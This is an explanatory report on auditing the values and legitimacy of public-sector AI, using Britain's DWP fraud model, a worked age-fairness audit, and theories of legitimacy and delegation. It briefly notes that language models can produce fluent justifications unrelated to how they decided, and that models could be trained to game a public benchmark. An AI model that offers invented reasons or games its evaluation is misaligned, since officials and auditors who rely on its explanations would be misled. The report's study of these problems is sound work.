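# Auditing the values and legitimacy of AI systems used by public bodies

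## What it means to audit the values of an AI system used by government

A value alignment audit is a structured check of whether an AI system acts on a stated set of values in actual use. Someone with a mandate to judge carries it out and reports a finding. Public bodies have reason to want such audits because they now use AI in work that used to rest on an official's judgement, such as deciding which benefit claims to review further or summarising a bill for legislators. A system may do this work quickly, and accurately on average, yet treat one group of citizens worse than another.

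### The systems and the power they hold

Some systems produce a score, such as the one Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and advances support new claimants until their first regular payment. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning classifier that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them before payment. A minister told MPs in October 2026 that DWP uses no AI model to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later, the department was testing another model to help pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*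 (2026).

Language models are used differently, to help officials read and write. California opened an assistant called Poppy to state employees in September 2025, and in March 2026 the Los Angeles Superior Court brought in an AI company to help with research, summaries and drafting. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) focuses less on any single output than on the effects of habitual use. Staff who work with one model every day may slowly adopt its way of framing problems and never see the policy options it tends to leave out.

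An AI agent acts through other software instead of giving an official a score or a draft. A benefits agent might read a claimant's change of address, update the record, recalculate the housing payment and send the claimant a letter before any official looks at the case.

Delegated authority is the power to affect people that a public body hands to a system, formally or in practice. Formally, the advances model has very little, since DWP stresses that a human always decides on a flagged request. But *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, also mentions requests that are approved automatically, and it puts the median extra wait for a flagged request that an official then approves at one day. So the model helps decide who waits. Its power over each person is small, but DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25.

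Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour in use matches a stated set of values, which auditors call the reference values. For a public body, these may come from the law, a civil service code or public judgement.

Trust here means willingness to rely on an institution or system without checking it oneself. Trust is warranted when it matches how trustworthy the institution or system is, so an audit can succeed by lowering trust. Legitimacy has two senses. In the normative sense, an institution has rightful authority if it is entitled to decide. In the sociological sense, it has perceived legitimacy if the people subject to its power believe that it exercises that power rightly. A ministry could apply an unlawful scoring rule for years while claimants, unaware of it, accepted every decision. The ministry would then have high perceived legitimacy without rightful authority.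 Conversely, a lawful and fair office with a bad reputation can have rightful authority but little perceived legitimacy.

### How an audit differs from other checks

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, and several professions have used it. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors compare a firm's practices with its stated practices and with the law. A value alignment audit does nearly the same for a ministry and its software. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. In one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback.

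AI auditing borrows from all of these. In 2021 Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi described auditing as a structured process for comparing an entity's past or present behaviour with standards, regulations or norms set in advance. When the norms are ethical principles, they call it ethics-based auditing. Mökander distinguishes between auditing the technology, by studying a system's outputs for different inputs, and auditing the process, by examining how the organisation manages quality. He argues that a workable audit needs elements of both.

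A benchmark test is much narrower than an audit. Testers give a model a fixed set of problems and compute a score, usually outside the offices where officials use it. The score helps buyers compare products, but they cannot tell from it how the chosen product will behave with a particular ministry's data and staff.

The organisation that wants an AI system normally writes the impact assessment, and does so before launch. In 2024, Canada's federal version was a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) say the main difference between an impact assessment and an audit is that an assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, while an audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail.

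Continuous monitoring does take place during use, but it produces figures and not a judgement on the system. DWP monitors the advances model and reports that it is about three times as effective at finding high-risk requests as a random control group. An auditor would want that figure, but it measures performance, and a model could be three times as effective as random selection while most of its mistakes fell on one group of claimants.

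*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses a broader definition of audit that includes risk assessments before deployment and ongoing monitoring. The advantage of the narrower definition is that "audited" implies somebody reached a judgement and can be held to it. Even an audit in the narrower sense may concern something other than values. In October 2026, Britain's National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation*, a value-for-money review that covered the department's culture, its appetite for risk and six case examples. The reviewers saw signs of better service and productivity, but establishing whether a given model treats claimants equally requires separate evidence.

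### The steps, with equal treatment as the value

The most detailed procedure is the criterion audit of Lam and colleagues, several of whom work at the auditing firm BABL AI. They define it as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. It has five stages: the auditor scopes the system, reviews documents that the audited organisation submits, verifies that evidence, publishes a report and certifies the outcome. To audit a public body's values, the auditor also has to choose reference values at the start, because no single statute supplies them all, and return at the end to check whether anyone fixed the faults.

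A welfare ministry might use a model to score benefit claims for risk of fraud and send the highest-scoring claims to investigators. The concern is that the model may not treat claimants of different ages equally.

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit by deciding what counts as the system. If investigators work down a ranked list and run out of time halfway, the list and the staffing belong in the audit along with the model. Lam and colleagues describe a similar case in hiring. Software spreads candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page, which an auditor would miss by testing only the scores.

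**Reference values.** Next the auditor writes down which standard defines "equal treatment". It might be equality law, the ministry's published commitments, or what a panel of citizens regards as fair. These standards can conflict, and people dispute which should prevail, so the auditor has to record the choice before any results come in.

**Criterion.** "Treat claimants of all ages equally" is too vague for an auditor to test. Lam and colleagues require criteria observable enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. One such criterion could be that if the model flags an age group at more than 1.25 times the rate of a comparison group, investigators must confirm fraud among that group's flagged claims at no less than 0.8 times the comparison group's rate. The aim is to allow extra flags only where there is extra fraud. DWP takes a similar approach to the advances model.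 It compares how often the model flags each group with how often officials find those flags correct, and treats a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. Other fairness measures can give a different result on the same data. The auditor can also add criteria about people. Lam and colleagues, for example, ask for a party who is accountable for the risk of bias and has real influence over changes to the product.

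**Evidence.** Suppose the ministry's records for one year contain the following.

| | Aged 35–44 (comparison) | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims flagged | 2,000 (4%) | 1,200 (6%) |
| Fraud confirmed among flagged claims | 600 (30%) | 240 (20%) |

The auditor can run the tests directly or check tests that the ministry has run. Lam and colleagues prefer checking the ministry's tests, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who do their own testing may be too involved to criticise it. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. For a ministry that already holds the records, a sensible compromise is to have staff repeat the calculation while the auditor watches. The auditor should also ask for a random sample of claims that the model did not flag, since the table has no record of fraud that nobody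 looked for.

**Judgement.** The disparate impact ratio, which is the older group's flag rate divided by the comparison group's, is 6/4, or 1.5. That is over the 1.25 limit, so the second half of the criterion applies. The ratio of confirmed fraud is 20/30, or about 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.76. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the model fails. The harm is that investigators put 4.8% of the older claimants through a check that found nothing, against 2.8% of the younger ones, although they found fraud in 1.2% of all scored claims in both groups.

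The calculations in an audit leave some questions to judgment. In the real case, DWP found that the advances model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, even though those flags were less often correct, and it wrote that the model was not working as effectively as expected. It also found that the model flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, while officials rejected flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. The department still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, citing the human decision, the short delays and the savings. These considerations are relevant, but the department that weighed them also owns the model. It could measure only age among the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few claimants in the flagged group had answered the equality questions.

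**Report.** Lam and colleagues require the published report to state at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The report can also record what fell outside the scope. If the imagined ministry holds no usable data on race and disability, that would include both. Without this record, readers may mistake a pass on age for a pass on equal treatment.

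**Repair.** The ministry retrains the model. Some months later the auditor applies the same criterion to new claims and asks what happened to the people whom investigators had checked needlessly. DWP likewise promised to retrain the advances model and repeat its analysis. Parliament can do some of the follow-up. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Public Accounts Committee found the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that DWP then committed to publishing analysis of bias. The exchange continued with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on an assessment of how effective the advances model is.

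### Who audits, and what they can see

Nearly every type of auditor has examined the advances model. DWP assessed the model's fairness itself, so the assessors had the data but also a reason to want a good result. The National Audit Office, which is outside the executive, looked at the model during its work on DWP's accounts and noted growing concern about fairness and transparency, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. Regulators have narrower mandates. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, examined the model on their behalf (IMA, 2026). It discussed the fairness assessment with DWP and drew on assurances from other organisations. This avoids repeating work, but a weakness in the first assessment can carry over into later ones.

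Contractors audit for a fee, which Lam and colleagues accept if strict safeguards apply, such as a ban on selling the client other services. The danger is "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, discusses this danger but still recommends mandatory audits for high-risk systems. Journalists, academics and campaigners need nobody's permission to investigate, and they can be blunt. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, for example, describes the advances model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". Some scholars, including Lam and colleagues, would not call such work an audit because the investigators have no formal access to the system.

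Auditors can have different levels of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and observe the outputs, which Cen and Alur liken to crash-testing a car. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the system's internals, such as the model's parameters and code. A further level of access covers the records of how people built and used the system, including the training data, the design decisions, and the logs of what officials did with each output.

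The auditor of the imagined fraud model would learn something different from each kind of access. Through queries alone, the auditor could submit the same claim twice, changing only the date of birth, and see whether the score changes. An unchanged score would not rule out age bias, because length of work history can stand in for age. White-box access would help the auditor see which features most affect the score. The records might explain why those features matter. If the model was trained on past investigations, and investigators used to concentrate on older claimants, it will have learned the same pattern.

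Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so only queries to the finished model give firm evidence about the one in use. They add that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions or how much care they took. When a government uses the system, queries also cannot show whether an investigator read the file or simply followed the score.

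Outsiders often have less than the minimum. DWP withholds the architecture, the description of the training data and even the scale of use from its public record of the advances model, under the law-enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. A researcher who tested the model with fictitious claims, as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers with fictitious résumés, would risk prosecution. The department's secrecy is understandable, because a fraudster who knew which features mattered could work around them. But an audit office or a regulator can read the material in confidence, so the risk of fraud doesn't justify withholding it from every auditor.

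## Whose values the audit checks, and what it can say about the right to govern

A different definition of equal treatment could have reversed the verdict on the imagined fraud model. Investigators found fraud in the same share of scored claims in both age groups, so an auditor who compared only those shares would have passed the model.

An auditor can take reference values from the law, the professional code of the civil service, the policy of the elected government, the considered judgement of the public, or the judgement of the people the system affects most. Each of these sources has a good claim to be used, but none is enough on its own.

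### Where the values could come from

The law already binds the public body, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. It is also precise enough for an auditor to identify real faults without a theory of fairness. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado whose programmers had built in income and asset limits that no law authorised. By applying those limits, the system ended breast cancer patients' cover under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes.

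But legislators rarely settle the choices inside a model. Software that predicts reoffending can err by keeping harmless people in jail or by releasing dangerous ones, and whoever sets the risk threshold trades one error for the other. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the constitutional principles all reasonable citizens share are too general to determine that threshold. It depends on disputed matters, such as how prison affects a person's chances of finding work. The law can also be unjust, and a system that faithfully applied an unjust law would pass the audit.

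A civil service code covers some of what statutes leave open. If a system takes over officials' work, it seems reasonable to hold it to the standard those officials had to meet. Adegboyega Ojo and colleagues take this approach in *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, an evidence brief for Canada's social science research council (SSHRC). They reviewed research on value alignment in light of the federal Values and Ethics Code for the Public Sector, and found that writers tend to invoke openness, equity, fairness and accountability when they discuss protecting human dignity, and effectiveness, reliability and professionalism when they give practical reasons for adopting AI. Only a couple of articles mentioned sustainability.

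A fraud model can easily serve effectiveness while harming equity, and a code that lists both does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. The most common obstacles in Ojo's review were of this kind, with organisations interpreting the same goals differently and prioritising different values. The brief suggests that departments publish "value scorecards" with metrics, targets and known limitations, which external auditors would verify periodically. A department would then have to commit to a ranking of values before the audit.

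Ranking values is political work, and an elected government has the best claim to do it. Stone and Mittelstadt base that claim on equality. Some people will always make decisions for others, but democracy keeps them on equal terms by giving each citizen the same influence over how they are governed. Politicians need not settle the technical details. For example, legislators make rules on capital and discrimination and let insurers set premiums within them.

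But governments often do not state how they rank their values. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets its management software balance costs, environmental targets and performance. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although no official chose this. An auditor looking for the city's policy would find little beyond a wish for efficiency. When a government does state its values, as the US executive did with its "Unbiased AI Principles" for federal purchases, the next government may reverse them.

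The people a system affects most suffer from its errors, and they know things officials do not. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a paper on the lessons of administrative law, notes that such people often have local knowledge that would improve an agency's decision. Claimants might know, for example, that a gap in someone's work history usually means the person was caring for a parent. According to the SSHRC brief, Indigenous communities found AI-assisted services insensitive to their norms, a fault that an auditor working from a general code could easily miss.

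But other people also have a stake. Claimants may want fewer fraud checks than taxpayers do, and neither group is obviously wrong. Consulting claimants is also not the same as getting their consent. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that valid consent requires good information and a reasonable alternative, but someone who needs a state benefit cannot apply for it elsewhere.

Auditors can sensibly start with the law as a minimum, then use stated government policy for trade-offs beyond it, and consult the public and the people affected where policy gives no guidance. They should state the source of each criterion in the report, because otherwise readers may mistake a minister's preference for a legal requirement.

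### Measuring a model against the public's reasoning

Nobody has written down the public's considered judgement, so an auditor who wants to use it must first find out what it is. Surveys are the most common method, according to the SSHRC brief, but experts increasingly recommend bringing people together to discuss the trade-offs. Frazier and Reddie build on that idea in a method they call public reasoning fidelity, which is so far only a proposal.

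Congress would create a Commission on Public AI Use, with a committee for each domain, such as courts or policing. Each committee would write hypothetical cases and keep them sealed until the test, so that developers could not train their models on them. It would also compile a record of the facts and competing arguments for each case. The organisers would draw a panel by lot, stratified to mirror the relevant population. Panel members would study the record, decide each case and give their reasons, and the models would receive the same material. The committee would then score each model on whether it reached a similar outcome to the panel and whether its reasoning reflected the same concerns, priorities and limiting principles.

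Suppose a benefit claimant has three unexplained bank deposits. The panel decides that the ministry should keep paying while it asks for an explanation, because the family may have nothing else to live on. One model recommends the same thing for the same reason. A second model recommends it because recovering a small sum would cost more than it saves. Both match the panel's outcome, but the second would score lower, and should, because it might cut the family off if the deposits were larger. Frazier and Reddie add that an official's explanation matters in itself, because it shapes how colleagues frame later cases.

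They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target. Sealed cases prevent developers from memorising answers, but developers could still train models to imitate the typical panel. The method also "rewards similarity, not quality", so when the public is mistaken, a model that reasons better than the public loses marks. If officials then adopt the winning model's habits of thought, the range of ideas in government may narrow.

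The public has no single view on abortion, firearms or immigration for a model to match, and almost nobody would hold the average of the two camps' positions. On these issues, Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model can present the strongest version of each side without consistently favouring one. On technical subjects, such as how much capital a regional bank should hold, a lay panel can judge the trade-offs once experts have explained the facts, but it will tend to follow the most persuasive expert framing. The quality of the score therefore depends on the committee that wrote the record. To keep appointments to the commission from becoming partisan, Frazier and Reddie would copy the US Sentencing Commission, where no party may hold more than a bare majority of seats and members serve staggered six-year terms.

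How serious these problems are depends on how agencies use the scores. Frazier and Reddie want agencies to give high-scoring models a significant preference when buying. They also describe a more modest use, showing officials where a model departs from the public so that they can decide whether law or expertise justifies the departure. Most of the difficulties come from the buying preference. Without it, developers would have much less reason to train for the score, and a model that disagrees with a mistaken majority would not be penalized if officials could defend the disagreement. The method looks well worth trying for the more modest use.

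The choice of panel needs more thought. For a model used in immigration cases, Frazier and Reddie want a panel that reflects the communities who appear before immigration courts. Such a panel would match the judgement of the people affected more closely than that of the public, and the two could differ sharply on immigration. The score is also only a benchmark, so an auditor would have to examine the model in use too.

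### Why alignment does not settle legitimacy

Even if a system matched its reference values perfectly, the public could still reject it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that alignment and legitimacy are separate goals. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely under evaluation. Legitimacy depends on whether whoever set those objectives had the right to do so, and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority.

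Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms let far more people publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should make the rules for speech. The example is suggestive, but many critics also thought the platforms did harm, so it is hard to tell how much of the backlash was about the firms' authority rather than the platforms' effects.

Abiri proposes three principles for making AI more legitimate. Integration means making the rules for a system through institutions that a society already recognises as entitled to make rules. For a fraud model, a statute or a public rulemaking could set what the model may optimise, and citizens could petition for changes and receive an answer. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with stable terms and a log of changes, so that claimants can roughly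 predict how the ministry will treat them. Contestation means a prompt review by someone impartial who can see the records and get both the decision and the underlying rule corrected.

An auditor could check for all of these. Abiri suggests that developers could translate a publicly adopted set of rules into a model's prompts and guardrails, which would let auditors compare the model's behaviour with a public text. The danger is "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that constrain nothing. Such appearances can be effective, and Abiri cites evidence from China that legal form alone made people more willing to accept even online censorship.

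Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, and claims to follow the political theorist David Beetham in treating it as a matter of belief. But Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, rejects that kind of definition, which he traces to the sociologist Max Weber. He calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster", partly because the definition implies that rulers can become legitimate through good public relations. Beetham considers power legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled have expressed consent through a recognised act such as voting.

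Beetham's example is the British electoral system. Britons believed in representation, but the system's results had diverged from the votes cast. He concluded that the system was losing legitimacy even before people publicly acknowledged the problem.

The disagreement affects what an auditor should look for. If legitimacy is a belief, an auditor can find out whether a fraud model has it by asking claimants. If Beetham is right, the auditor will find better evidence in the public record, which can show whether the model is lawful, whether its rules fit the society's values, and whether people have consented in some recognised way to the power behind it. Abiri's principles still apply under Beetham's account and may even fit it better, since they are mostly about who makes the rules and how officials justify them. But Beetham still judges a society by its own shared beliefs, which may be unjust,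 so passing his test doesn't show that authority is rightful.

### Whether good results confer legitimacy

One could reply to Abiri that good results also confer legitimacy. If a model finds more fraud than officials did, with fewer needless checks, claimants may accept it for that reason, and perhaps they should.

This is partly right as a prediction about what people will accept. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) treats legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is proper and just, and so to defer to it voluntarily. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* examines whether courts gain legitimacy by finding the truth and punishing justly, or by using fair procedures. Results mattered to some degree, but the strongest effect came directly from people's views of how fair the procedures were.

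That finding supports Abiri's argument, but its details fit the argument less well. Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* divides procedural fairness into fair decision-making, which includes voice and neutrality, and fair treatment of the person, which includes trust and respect. In the study of courts, the influence came mostly from whether people saw judges as trustworthy and concerned about them. Abiri's principle of contestation provides mainly for voice and neutrality. If claimants resemble the public in that study, an appeal form and an impartial reviewer may win less acceptance than a caseworker who plainly cares what happens to them.

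The reply is more controversial as a claim about who is entitled to decide. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson and Joseph Raz, have defended versions of the view that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt disagree. A person may be a much better investor than a reckless friend, and wish the friend well, without having any right to take over the friend's finances. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore separate who may hold power from how it should be used and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how power is used, so even a perfect record on all of them doesn't explain why this person or firm should decide.

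The example is more convincing about friends than about ministries. The friend can manage alone, but somebody has to decide who receives a benefit, and results are a good reason to prefer one lawful arrangement to another. Stone and Mittelstadt partly allow for this. They accept that an illegitimate government may be justified in enforcing a good law, as apartheid South Africa was in enforcing its law against murder. They also accept that an authority can lose legitimacy when it breaks limits on its power. So a failed audit may show that a ministry has exceeded what the legislature authorised, but a passed audit cannot show that the legislature authorised the system in the first place.

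A ministry could answer that it has had the power to investigate fraud for decades and has merely bought a new tool. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that existing authority often carries over, but they think it needs renewing when automation changes who holds the power or what the power is. They cite COMPAS, a risk score that American judges have used in deciding whom to detain before trial. COMPAS gave a private company, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. The fraud model's auditor can look for a similar shift by asking whether the ministry or the vendor set the threshold for a flag.

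### Delegation that officials do not control

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) explains how such shifts happen without anyone intending them. In ideal delegation, an official sets the goal, the system does only what serves that goal, and the official understands how relying on the system affects their own beliefs. The official then remains fully responsible. Loi and Spielkamp think this is rare and describe three ways real delegation falls short.

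With distributed responsibility, too many people contribute to the outcome. For example, a recruiter with little time and poor training uses software to rate applicants' CVs, and her managers push her to use it for every vacancy. If the software treats applicants unfairly, it is hard to say whether she, her managers or someone else should answer for it.

Induced acceptance occurs when people rely on a tool because the alternatives are worse, even though it serves someone else's goals. A woman may join a social network because all her friends use it, although its designers built it to maximise her screen time. A ministry that depends on one vendor could be in a similar position.

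In acceptance through ignorance, people go along with a system that they would reject if they understood it. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a man who joins an experiment on a dating app without understanding it. The app pairs him with the person it rates as his worst match. The match turns out well because his idea of a good partner was misguided, but he was never in control. An official who trusts a score out of habit, without knowing its limits, is not in control either.

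All this makes it harder for an official to answer for a decision. The recruiter can honestly say that she ranked the applicants as fairly as she could in the time she had, but that does not justify the ranking if the software was unsuitable for that vacancy and she had no way of knowing.

Loi and Spielkamp give two arguments for auditing such systems. The practical argument is that people behave better when somebody checks, and it depends on evidence that checking works. The democratic argument is that citizens in a democracy are entitled to hold public authorities to account, whether or not this improves the results. For example, a software company's chief executive might have better moral judgement than the government and have the software follow sounder principles than the ministry asked for. Citizens would end up better off, but they would lose some of their self-government because they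 could not hold the executive to account. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign form of technocracy. The philosopher Pettit similarly argues, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, that only popular control of the state keeps its power from dominating people.

Citizens can exercise this right directly, if the government publishes enough information, or through auditors. Relying on auditors works only if they have a right to ask specific questions and get truthful answers, someone can impose sanctions, and the auditors themselves answer to the public. DWP's assessment of its own advances model cannot meet these conditions. The National Audit Office comes much closer because it has statutory rights of access and reports to Parliament. Loi and Spielkamp reviewed 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector and found many demands for documentation and testing but little clarity about what auditors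 are entitled to.

The democratic argument shows that governments owe citizens some kind of audit, but not how thorough or frequent it should be. Deciding that means returning to the practical argument and asking which audits find faults and get them fixed.

### What administrative law says about handing over power

Long before AI, legislatures gave power to agencies that knew more than they did and might drift from their original purpose. Caputo draws on the American rules for managing this problem. He mainly asks whether people should let AI systems help govern AI, but most of the rules apply at least as naturally to a benefits office.

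Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of power, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. For a fraud model, the equivalent would be an instruction on how the ministry should weigh money saved against needless checks. "Reduce fraud" would be too vague to guide that choice, though American courts have very rarely struck down a statute for such vagueness. Caputo also suggests that some decisions, such as those on autonomous AI in the military, may need to stay largely under human control.

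Other rules make up for judges' lack of expertise. A court may be unable to tell whether an agency chose the right limit for a pollutant, but it can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its real reasons rather than a justification invented later. Agencies must also give notice of new rules and consider the public's comments. Calo and Citron report that Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through this process, which meant that programmers were, in effect, making policy.

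Calo and Citron think automation can threaten the case for having agencies at all. Legislatures delegate power to agencies for their expertise and flexibility. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm, which cut one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect its errors. Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise never entitled anyone to rule, so losing it cannot be the basic problem. They may be right in principle, but if a legislature delegated a decision because the agency had expert nurses, an agency that stops using their judgement has undermined the reason for the delegation.

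The analogy has limits. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe in *The Digital Gorilla* that the American doctrines on delegation and due process presuppose human decision-makers. This matters for the duty to give real reasons, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, and that justification may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo is more hopeful and thinks methods for inspecting a model's workings might eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about an agency's. Until they do, an auditor should treat a model's explanation as a claim to test. The same caution applies to public reasoning fidelity, since half of its score depends on the reasons a model gives.

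### What an audit can establish

An audit can establish whether a system acted on stated values, within a given scope and period. It can also establish facts that bear on authority, such as which official approved the values, which law permits the use, and whether claimants' appeals were properly reviewed. Without judging how much home care the state should provide, auditors in Arkansas could have found that nobody at the agency understood the system.

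An audit cannot show that the values it checks against are the right ones. If the imagined ministry's criterion had allowed needless checks on older claimants at up to twice the younger group's rate, the model would have passed, and the calculation would have been just as sound.

An audit also cannot show that a ministry should automate the task at all. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this question from how a system treats some groups relative to others, since a system may treat every group alike and still be one that nobody should use. *Against Predictive Optimization* raises the question about all systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then decide how to treat them. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that discussing a system's fairness before establishing its legitimacy tacitly endorses the power of whoever runs it. This would be too strict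 as advice to auditors, because people are subject to these systems now and an audit may be the only way to discover that one is harming them. But a ministry can use a published pass to end debate about whether the system should exist, even though the auditor never examined that question.

Santoro also complains that audits come too late, because designers have already built the important trade-offs into the system by the time auditors see the outcomes. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political failures to decide which trade-offs are acceptable, and he wants governments to set limits on a system before they award the contract. Auditors cannot make the political decision, but they can report that nobody has made it. In the imagined ministry, investigators made four needless checks for every fraud they found among older claimants, and about 2.3 among younger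 ones. If no minister decided how many needless checks would be acceptable, the auditor can tell parliament, which can set a limit or end the scoring.

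## How laws and policies tie scrutiny to a system's power

Governments can decide before a system goes live how closely somebody must examine it. Canada does so through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the European Union through its AI Act of 2024. The United States uses M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo on buying language models. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only software that employers use in hiring and promotion, but it requires an independent audit every year.

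| Rule | What sets the level of scrutiny | What it requires | When review recurs | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (levels as in the 2023 text) | A questionnaire score, which gives an impact level from I to IV | Published impact assessment; peer review from level II; a human final decision at levels III and IV | On a schedule the department chooses, and when the system's function or scope changes | The department, plus experts it consults before launch |
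| M-25-21 (US) | Whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, public feedback | On the agency's own schedule, and after significant modifications | The agency, including a reviewer who did not help develop the system |
| M-26-04 (US) | Whether the agency is buying a language model, and for what use | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality; vendor documents; a feedback channel | No set interval | The vendor supplies evidence and the agency judges it |
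| EU AI Act | Whether the use is on a list of high-risk purposes | Rights impact assessment by public bodies; human oversight; logs; monitoring after launch | Assessment before first use, with updates when circumstances change; continuing monitoring | The public body and the vendor, under national regulators |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Whether a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion in hiring | Bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Every year | An independent auditor |

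Only New York requires an outsider to examine a system in use and publish the result. Canada's peer reviewers may be outsiders, but they report before launch. Under the other rules, the public body or the vendor does most of the checking.

### Canada's points system

Canadian departments fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, when they start designing a system and again before launch. Since 2024 it has grown to 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, including 55 for the data, 52 for the impact and only 8 for the decision itself. A system with up to 25% of the points is at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III, and above 75% at level IV.

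Under the directive's April 2023 text, a level I system needs no peer review. At level II the department must consult at least one qualified expert, such as an academic or a specialist contractor, and publish the review or a plain summary of it. At level III a person must make the final decision, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Level IV requires two experts and the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Peer review still starts at level II, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

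The scoring can let a ministry avoid one of the most important safeguards by reporting enough of the others, although it is reasonable to give some credit for safeguards. Suppose the imagined ministry's fraud model gets 90 points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the ministry's answers about safeguards earn at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. Under the 2023 text, the model no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

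The Treasury Board Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On questions about risk, this lowers the score, so a department whose vendor won't explain how its model works could receive a lower level than one whose vendor does.

Departments set their own schedule for reviewing the assessment. The guidance suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases, affects many people, works in a fast-changing environment or is at level III or IV. However, it does not specify an interval, so a department could meet the rule with very infrequent reviews.

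One of the 2023 directive's most useful provisions for auditors concerns software licences. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, and the right to authorise outsiders to do the same. That should prevent a vendor from blocking an audit by invoking trade secrets.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers not only fully automated decisions but also systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer decides. It also covers pilots that affect real clients. It excludes rules that need no judgement, such as a legal age limit of 18, and general work such as research and drafting, so the habitual use of language models that concerns Frazier and Reddie mostly falls outside it. Some institutions, including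 the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt, as are systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly since.

### The American test of a "principal basis"

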